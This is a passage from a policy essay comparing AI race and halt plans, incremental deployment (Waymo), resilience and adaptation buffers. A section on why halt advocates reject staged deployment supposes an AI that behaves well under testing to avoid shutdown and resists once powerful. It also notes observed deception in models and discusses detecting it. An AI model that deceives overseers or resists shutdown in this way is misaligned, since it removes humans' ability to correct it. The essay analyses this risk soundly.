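Organisations may also narrow their options without calculating anything. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* summarises a 1981 paper in which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations all respond to serious threats by taking in less information, from fewer sources, while control passes to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. They suggested that both changes push people towards whatever response they have practised most.

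The theory's predictions depend on where people think the threat comes from and whether they expect to win. If a group faces an outside threat that it thinks it can beat, the theory predicts that members will rally behind their leaders, press one another to agree and ignore unusual solutions. If the group blames its own failings or expects to lose, the theory predicts less cohesion, unstable leadership and more dissent. An American official who sees China as the threat and expects the United States to win fits the first case well. A campaigner for a halt who privately expects to fail fits the second, and the theory would predict that the movement will argue more and try more things. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction on people who work on AI.

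Staw, Sandelands and Dutton thought that falling back on habit could be exactly right when circumstances are changing gradually, because what worked before will probably work again. It does harm when change is radical and past experience no longer applies. This should worry both camps, since both say that advanced AI will be unlike anything before it. A defence ministry's habit is to build the weapon before its rival does, and an arms-control campaigner's is to draft a treaty modelled on the nuclear ones. Either response could turn out to be right, but its familiarity is not evidence that it is.

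The theory of threat rigidity has only moderate support. It is based on existing studies, and much of the evidence about individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. Those studies used "threat" and "control" in overlapping senses, and the original paper acknowledges that this made its conclusions more speculative than is ideal. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the work that followed and found the theory popular but underdeveloped. Researchers still need to establish which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. Threat rigidity is best treated as a plausible suspicion about any group that feels threatened.

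One way to check that suspicion in a particular case is to see whether an organisation has also stopped discussing options that are fast but unfamiliar. The lead-time argument counts only against slow options, so the deadline can't be the reason the organisation stopped discussing fast ones.

### Urgency as a justification

Leaders can also use a deadline to defend measures that it doesn't support. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements by prominent figures in AI and argues that they portray AGI as both imminent and remote. They use its imminence to argue that investors must move quickly and regulators should stay out of the way, but nobody can hold them to a date because they also present AGI as remote and define it vaguely. The paper cites Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed, as spending that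 its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. It argues that this kind of hype narrows political debate by presenting one future as unavoidable and resistance to it as futile.

Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as a fiction because it is "not technically feasible", a judgement that was already contested in 2025 and is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. He also interprets selected statements and does not measure whether talk of urgency changed any particular decision. But his complaint about urgency doesn't depend on the date being false, because people can use a real deadline as an excuse too.

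A short timeline becomes an excuse when the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If AI will arrive early, that is a reason to prefer measures that work quickly, but every side has such measures. A company can buy more chips this year, and a government can also require safety tests. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast for 2027 that companies should pause, while an advocate of racing could conclude that they should accelerate. Defending either policy by the date alone leaves out the dispute over control, which is most of the argument.

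Arguments for caution can rely on urgency in the same way. People often argue that governments should plan for early AI because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues accept some of this argument but warn that, taken to extremes, it could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Precautions can also do harm that is easy to miss. Rules written in a hurry may favour large companies over small ones or prevent people from using AI for defence, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged.

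### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Forecasts can affect the date they are meant to predict. When respected forecasters say AGI is near, investors provide money and talented people change jobs, which may speed up development. A forecast that AGI is far off may have the opposite effect. The best-documented example is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the American chip industry then adopted it as the baseline for its shared plans, and companies came to believe that they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

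Something similar is probably happening with AI, though it is hard to say how much. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion explicitly to fund AGI research, in what Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest funding round ever for a private technology start-up. Investors would probably not have put in so much if they had expected AGI only in 2080. But they could also see ChatGPT's users and revenue, so forecasts alone may not have attracted the money. Belief in a forecast is also not enough to make it come true, since chip makers kept to Moore's law only as long as engineers could find ways to do it.

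A forecast can also help make itself false. If enough officials believe that superintelligence will arrive in 2030, they may regulate or delay it, and *AI 2040* expresses the hope that they will. A shared expected date can also help researchers and regulators coordinate their preparations. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. In that case, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and there may be more time than they predicted for the slow options they discourage.

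A lone researcher can take a self-fulfilling forecast at face value without error, because investors will spend their money whatever the researcher believes, and the early date is real even if the forecast helped cause it. A large government's reaction, however, helps determine the date. If it spends heavily to reach AGI by 2030, the forecast may come true partly because of that spending, leaving too little time for the government's slower options.

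## What published plans include and leave out

If expecting advanced AI soon leads people to drop slow options, their plans should contain few of them. Plans for racing mostly fit this prediction. Plans for halting fit it less well, because several include tool AI (AI that people direct and that doesn't pursue goals of its own), lasting institutions and decades of research. They usually put a ban on superintelligence first, to make time for the rest.

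### Plans for winning the race

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released in June 2024. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) recounts its argument that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027, and that whichever of the United States and China reached superintelligence first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Aschenbrenner also expected the American government to take charge of building AGI within a few years, and wanted AI systems to do much of the alignment research. He therefore kept two of the slow options but put them on much shorter schedules. A single government project would do the job of institutions that normally develop over decades, and automated researchers would do in months what might take people many years.

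The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological competition, published a shorter plan in January 2025. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* points out that China had at least two national programmes openly aimed at AGI, while the United States had none by that name. The memo contrasts moonshots, which are large national efforts towards one ambitious goal, with the Biden administration's preference for "pilot programs", and treats that preference as a reason the United States might fall behind. A pilot programme is a small version of incremental deployment, in which officials try something, watch what happens and then decide whether to expand it. But SCSP also wanted the government to have strategy teams for both the short and the long term.

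In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want the United States to compete in AI, but they also want every country to be afraid of sprinting for sole control of superintelligence. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. The other two parts of the strategy are keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue groups (nonproliferation) and using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces (competitiveness).

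None of these three parts is one of the four slow options, although nonproliferation would need lasting export-control agencies. Deterrence suits a short timeline particularly well. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is already easy enough for the threat to exist, so governments wouldn't have to spend years creating it. If the threat stopped every country from sprinting, it would also allow time for slower measures, much as a halt would.

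### Plans for a halt

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accommodates all four slow options, though it changes some of them considerably. The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This limit was slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and officials could pause them if the AI showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using the AI they already had.

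The treaty would therefore make the development of mid-sized models gradual and closely watched, but it would not allow incremental deployment of the most advanced ones. MIRI's researchers argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Incremental deployment would show that a model was dangerous only after it had been built and released.

The treaty would leave more room for tool AI, with exemptions from the start for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some of these could exceed the 10²⁴ limit under supervision.

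The treaty would also set up institutions meant to last. A council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body with divisions for tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and controlling research. Members would review the treaty every three years. But the treaty would start abruptly, giving countries 120 days to find every large cluster of AI chips on their territory and move it into declared facilities.

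Alignment research would continue throughout the halt, but governments would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, because a limit on computing alone would soon stop working. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three every year, or 81 over four years. An AI that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would then take only about 1.2 × 10²², barely enough to require an inspector.

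MIRI's researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. One of their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions is a years-long record of success in alignment research. They also reject Aschenbrenner's shortcut of having AI do the research, because they think early AGI might not be able to solve the problem quickly and nobody could be confident that it was trying to.

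The proposal has its own problem with lead time. Governments were not ready to sign such a treaty in 2025, so MIRI's researchers sketch a six-stage path that starts with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information and reaches the full treaty at stage four. They give no dates, but they mention that one of their models, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. A path that long would be far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence in 2028.

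The treaty also aims to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, because otherwise governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. A year later, METR estimated that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that time to do this may be running out.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, countries create laws and institutions that prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between countries. The third phase is the first to address what the plan calls the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control, including ways to measure intelligence and engineering methods that make AI safe by design.

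ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, explained the 20-year schedule in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He thought superintelligence might be three to 15 years away but did not consider the exact date very important, since the problem of controlling it would be unsolved either way. He chose 20 years partly to force planners to ask whether their measures would hold for that long. He also thought new institutions and a new science take about that long to build, and said people who know how slowly institutions develop tend to worry that 20 years is too short. So an early forecast led him to a longer plan, because he expects the ban to create the time the rest of the plan needs.

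Miotti wants people to keep AI as a tool. His plan also includes institutions and slow science, but it leaves most AI development alone. He expected work and education to look completely different within five to ten years even without superintelligence, yet the plan does little to slow the deployment of ordinary AI.

The AI Futures Project's scenario in *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is the clearest example of people who expect AI soon planning beyond the next few years. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen said development should happen over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Rodriguez and Cox describe that decade as a cautious period in which people solve alignment, spread the power of AI widely and keep the process reversible. Economic growth would still roughly double every year.

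Plan A also depends on inspection. Auditors would watch data centres and chip factories, and according to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places where it could check on them. China would have similar access in America. This auditing would need a substantial organisation for as long as the deal lasted.

Some advocates of halting give tool AI a much larger role. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Aguirre argues against building AGI and devotes a chapter to what people should build instead.

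The plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Slow deployment | Narrow or tool AI | Lasting institutions | Slow research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP | Prefers moonshots to pilot programmes | Aims for AGI | National programmes, with some long-term planning | Moonshots instead |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not a main part | Not a main part | Needed for nonproliferation | Not a main part |
| *An International Agreement* | Only for models below a size limit | Yes, from the start | Yes, reached in stages | Yes for alignment; banned for more capable general AI |
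| *A Narrow Path* | Little | Yes, throughout | Yes, national and then international | Yes, mostly in the last phase |
| *AI 2040* | Yes, over about a decade | General AI, developed more slowly | Yes, for inspection | Yes, a decade of alignment work |

Advocates of halting have dropped few of the slow options and mostly changed their order. The order matters because if governments never agree to a ban, the third phase of *A Narrow Path* never begins, and the plan delivers none of its slow science. MIRI's researchers partly avoid this problem by listing work that could start immediately, such as recruiting people to monitor AI, funding safety research and running trial inspections. Governments would need that work for a ban, and some of it would be useful without one.

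In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) take AGI seriously but start from neither a race nor a ban. They argue that humanity needs two things before it can enjoy the benefits of AI. The first is arrangements under which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives. The second is a global security system stable enough for countries to build those arrangements. Both sound like they would take decades, and they are the proposal's main goal.

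### The Two Moonshots exercise

People who write published plans have time to think, but RAND, where Predd works, has also studied what people recommend under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times, in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later they heard that a leading American company had passed a threshold that it claimed was AGI and wanted direct government support.

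Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the series' shared format in *Infinite Potential*, a companion report on a different scenario. Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. They typically play senior members of the National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and note-takers record the discussion. RAND chooses participants for their careers and knowledge. In an article about the series, Girven says they have included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In the companion scenario, about a cyberattack by rogue AI, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former officials.

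In Two Moonshots, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had left to act, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal processes. Participants who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

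Participants also looked for ways to help American companies move faster. They often suggested investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some proposed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They were less sure about the facts behind these ideas, and wanted the government to be able to check the companies' technical claims and quickly work out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

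*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, also links first-mover advantage to haste, using a mathematical model. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. If the perceived benefit of being first is larger than the perceived risk of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. Neither can then slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, even if both would be better off slowing down together. The basic model assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so neither can choose to halt. The model shows what follows from a belief in first-mover advantage, but it doesn't test whether that belief is true.

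An exercise like Two Moonshots is good at revealing which judgements a decision depends on. Girven describes the purpose of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercise can't show what a real government would do, because two hours of light role-play have none of the consequences of a real decision. It also can't show that lack of time caused anyone's advice, because participants came with their own views about China and AGI, and every group faced the same Chinese target of 12 months. To measure the effect of a deadline, RAND could tell half the groups that China expected to need ten years, then compare their advice with that of the other half.

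The exercises' format also leaves out slow options. Smith and colleagues say that the exercises are set only 12 to 18 months in the future because AI is improving so rapidly, and that participants should assume technology and politics have hardly changed. Participants therefore can't use an institution that would take a decade to build. RAND has a sensible reason for this design, since it expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and wants officials to practise for them. In some sessions, participants also end by discussing what the government could have done beforehand, which lets them consider slower preparations.

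The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) made a similar choice in a report on competition between the United States and China. It assumed that AGI is imminent or already exists, and left aside whether it will arrive. That is a reasonable way to study the consequences of AGI, but an official who read only such studies would learn very little about what to do if AGI came late.

### Strategies that people gave up

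People working on AI safety have sometimes dropped strategies openly. A forum post from early 2025, addressed to people in the field, said that recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. It advised readers to discount heavily any plan that relied on several years of work, such as protecting AI models from the most capable attackers, if that was still five or more years away. It also told readers to stay ready for longer timelines, but to make sure they could explain how their work would have an effect within a few years.

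The post treats short timelines as a reason to abandon slow work, but they were only one of seven developments behind this advice. Others were the return of President Trump, new reasoning models and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The post gave lower priority to five kinds of work, four of them mainly, it seems, because of the change of president: cooperation with Britain and the European Union, treaties not designed to appeal to Trump, strict national legislation, and appeals to the American left. Only the fifth, controlling access to computing power, was downgraded partly for lack of time, because export controls might not hurt China's AI industry soon enough. DeepSeek's efficiency was another reason. The post's author also thought an international agreement had become more important and recommended building a mass movement, which usually takes a long time.

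Believing in short timelines can also make people accept options they would otherwise refuse. Kannegieter argued in 2024 that if leaders believe a struggle for survival will be over in a few years, they can justify almost anything that might help them win. He mentioned nationalising AI companies, restricting the participation of foreign researchers and banning some large models. He compared the danger to the Cold War, when fear of communism ruined many lives at home and the domino theory helped lead the United States into Vietnam.

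Kannegieter accepted that such measures might be necessary if the threat were imminent. But he objected that they could stifle the collaboration that makes AI safer, and argued that with ten more years governments could work on alignment and build trust with rivals instead. His technical reasons for doubting an early date now look weak, since he thought that language models could not reason. His policy argument doesn't depend on them, because it requires only that the date be uncertain. He supported it with historical analogies, although the participants in Two Moonshots who wanted to bypass normal government processes were following the logic he described.

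Short deadlines are usually said to make governments neglect slow options. Kannegieter's examples suggest that they can also lead governments to damage those options. A laboratory that loses its foreign researchers may need years to replace them, which would make slow options harder to pursue if AGI did not arrive until 2040.

*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes options being dropped before anyone has compared them. Salvaggio thinks people who regard AGI as inevitable have shaped the vocabulary of AI policy, so that outsiders who use other terms seem unhelpful or political. At the meetings he attended, people apologised before raising doubts. They readily discussed laws to stop AGI from controlling society, but avoided discussing how AI companies might control society. He wanted them to consider the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car whose dangerous design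 led to lasting changes in how manufacturers build cars. Salvaggio's evidence is his own experience, and much of his scepticism about AI's abilities looks outdated after 2026. But ordinary product safety rules would be worth discussing on any timeline, so lead times may not explain why they were left out.

### A comparison with climate deadlines

Climate policy has had a similar dispute. In 2019 Asayama and colleagues argued that the fixed deadlines becoming common in climate politics distort choices. A climate deadline is partly a convention. Damage from warming increases gradually, so a wind farm that opens two years after the deadline still prevents some of it, and rejecting the wind farm for being late would be a mistake.

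The same criticism is weaker against an AI deadline if the first superintelligence will settle the future for everyone. But an AI deadline deserves more suspicion than a climate deadline in one way, because nobody knows when superintelligence would arrive, whereas governments can choose a year for a climate target and measure emissions against it.

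## Slow, incremental deployment

Incremental deployment means widening an AI system's use in small steps, each taken only after people have seen the effects of the previous one. A hospital might try a diagnostic tool on one ward, fix what goes wrong, and then offer it to the other wards. Among the main plans for a race or a halt, only *AI 2040* comes close to this, spreading the arrival of advanced AI over about a decade.

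AI companies use a similar phrase, "iterative deployment", for releasing one model after another and learning from how the public uses each. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes how the leading companies raced to get their latest technology to consumers from the debut of ChatGPT in 2022 until the spring of 2026. An unexplained failure stops a system from moving to the next stage under incremental deployment, whereas a company practising iterative deployment can release its next model to everyone as soon as it is ready, even if the last one still has faults.

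Fast release does catch some faults. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Users could see the problem, and it did little harm. Faults in a medical or financial system may take much longer to notice and do far more harm.

### What sets the pace

The learning loop has four stages: a limited release, a failure that somebody notices, a repair and a wider release. AI can speed up the repair but helps less with the other three. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars have to learn on real roads, so developers had to keep each release small enough to be safe.

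Narayanan and Kapoor draw this comparison in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and they give a medical example of why the loop matters. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the test data the tool was partly copying a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. A hospital needs the warning before the diagnosis, when that input is not yet available. More tests on the same records would probably have missed the mistake, but a trial on a few wards that counted missed cases would probably have caught it.

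People must also be able to tell that the AI caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where AI chooses what users see. After a crash, investigators can usually find out whether the vehicle was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. A company could introduce a new feed one city at a time for ten years and learn very little about its effect on teenagers or elections.

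Many organisations already adopt AI slowly when mistakes are costly. For an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 ways in which organisations predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because nobody can test a complex model in every situation it will meet. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also impose their own requirements. And because much of what an organisation knows is never written down, each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to deploy AI and learn from the results for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow adoption will remain the norm in high-stakes work.

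If they are right, a lot of incremental deployment will happen without anyone choosing it as a strategy. But these speed limits apply only where there is a regulator or a cautious customer. An AI company that uses its own models for research has neither, and the AI Futures Project thinks such companies will determine how fast AI advances.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo's driverless taxi service is the best-documented case of slow deployment. Google began the project in 2009. By late 2023, Waymo had reported just over 7 million miles with no human driver, and by September 2024 the total had more than tripled, according to The Washington Times (2024). It reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026, almost 90% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

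Waymo compares its record with an estimate of how human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These figures also show why learning takes so long when failures are rare. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, ordinary drivers would have had only one or two serious crashes over Waymo's first 7 million miles, so even a perfect record would have proved little. Over 271 million miles they would have had about 58, while Waymo had about three. Better programming could not have produced that evidence in 2023, because the cars had not yet driven enough miles.

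Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but it calculates them from legally required crash reports and publishes enough data for outsiders to check them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, the institute counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports.

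Waymo's comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, so it provides little evidence of how safe the cars are there. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in California only in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service, out of 13 where the company operated.

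In May 2026, about six months after the launch, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. California restricted the service, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes and began bringing the rides back in late July. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite the earlier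 restriction and fixes.

Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Officials acted on near misses, which are much more common than serious crashes, so they could respond years before injury statistics would have been informative. They also stopped only the part that was failing, and Waymo's cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. But the first repair didn't work, and after the return to service the same failure recurred, a little under six months after the May failures. That cycle involved a single kind of hazard, in an industry where failures are easy to see and a regulator can order the cars off the road.

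Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so an older version's driving record may not show how the current version drives. AI models change much faster than cars do, so a regulator who spent three years studying one model would finish when hardly anyone still used it.

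### Why both camps leave it out

Advocates of racing fear losing a lead, especially once AI can improve itself. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI being able to do this by 2028 at 60%. A country that stopped for six months after every failure could fall behind one that didn't.

But slow deployment doesn't require slow research, because a laboratory can keep improving its models while hospitals and banks adopt them cautiously. The delay would still reduce the laboratory's revenue, leaving it less money for chips, which could slow research somewhat. Advocates of racing therefore have good reason to resist limits on sales, but less reason to object when a hospital spends a year testing a model.

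Narayanan and Kapoor add that careless deployment mostly hurts the country that allows it. They compare AI products to nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race for power stations, and public alarm about safety badly held back nuclear power in many places. They also think caution helped Waymo commercially. Its rival Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These are only a few companies, and Waymo had a rich parent that could afford to wait, but moving slowly doesn't seem to have made Waymo lose to its rivals.

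Advocates of halting object because they doubt that lessons from weak systems will carry over to superintelligence. An AI might behave well during tests and early use because it recognises that misbehaving would get it shut down, then act differently once it has enough power to resist. In that case, a dangerous system would produce a long record of good behaviour, and each successful step would make people more willing to take the next.

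Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system would fail in more obvious ways first. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception, and society can build defences that do not depend on the model's honesty.

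The paperclip example deals well with an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but much less well with an AI that understands them and hides what it intends to do. Handling the second case depends on whether people can still detect deception as AIs get better at it, and experience with weaker models is only partial evidence about stronger ones.

A decisive system may also be used first inside the company that built it. An AI doesn't need customers to design its own successor, so it could do the most dangerous work before any public release. Lawfare argues that government controls on release can miss some of the most serious future risks because those risks might come from companies' internal use. METR's November assessment of Anthropic makes this concern more pressing, since the acceleration it estimated came largely from AI used inside the company. If staged release applies only to the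 public, it doesn't cover internal use, where a fast takeoff would probably start.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Even an AI far short of superintelligence could help people hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Nonproliferation tries to limit who can build or obtain such AI. Resilience means spreading defences, and the capacity to recover, across society so that an attack does less damage. Releasing AI slowly helps with both approaches, but each requires different work in the meantime.

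Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting access to AI capabilities. The knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, and costs keep falling, so governments would have to impose ever stricter controls to keep a capability scarce. If the controls worked, many products would rely on a few companies' models, and a single flaw could affect all of them. They give the example of computer worms in the 2000s, which spread so well because so many people used Microsoft Windows. They also doubt that safeguards within a model can reliably prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a scam, whereas email filters and web browsers can block the scam whoever wrote it.

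They admit that some of their proposals would backfire if they are wrong about superintelligence. Early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help in any case. But they also favour competition and open models, which anyone can download and alter, and both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously while staying ready to change course. Changing course is hard with open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

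Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will change the job market slowly, but not their confidence about safety. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the two arguments are largely separate, so someone can accept one and reject the other. Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thinks this could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

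In their 2026 reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan set out what makes a government measure extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think its justification should be. They recall that in the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

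The reply also concedes that the speed limits on useful adoption offer little protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital committee or retrain a workforce. Kapoor and Narayanan instead argue for relying on defence. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and defenders learned to use them even though attackers could download them too. Biological attacks require materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not the buyer used AI.

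They acknowledge that governments neglect such work because resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government does badly. The president can restrict a few AI companies by acting alone. A short deadline makes this difference matter more, because officials can issue an order within days, while power companies and hospitals may take years to install the better defences they need.

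### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner offers a way to combine the two approaches. She starts from the fact that the best models keep getting more expensive to train while any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. She asks readers to imagine that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

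Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability appearing in the leading models and spreading to everyone. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by securing the computer systems of water and power companies or stockpiling protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, without aiming to restrict it permanently, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise urge societies to reduce the harm from AI that has already spread, because controlling its spread becomes harder as more developers can build it.

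Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the buffer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier.

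AISI's prices illustrate Toner's point about cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. AISI did not claim that open models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026, so the gap in ability between open and closed models could widen again.

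A buffer of 4 to 7 months is short for the work it has to cover. Just Security notes that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install a security update after its release, and somebody has to find the flaw and write the update first. According to Aspen Digital, new models have greatly increased the speed and number of flaw discoveries since April 2026, but repairs have not increased to match. A hospital with old equipment and two technicians may need longer than the buffer allows.

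Toner acknowledges that her idea has limits. She thinks humanity's chances are poor if several new threats, an economic upheaval and a possible loss of control all arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less optimistic that adaptation would help against machines more capable than people, because nobody has experience with that problem.

### The limited releases of 2026

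Anthropic tried something close to Toner's approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, along with $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers maintain software that much of the internet relies on, and promised a report within 90 days on how security practices should change. This gave defenders a head start, and Anthropic could in principle delay the public version until they had learned from using the model.

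By late June some observers thought the head start was nearly over. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the agencies as believing that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands any longer. That is a good reason to fix software quickly, but it doesn't show that holding Mythos back was pointless, because a few months' delay helps anyone who uses it to make those fixes.

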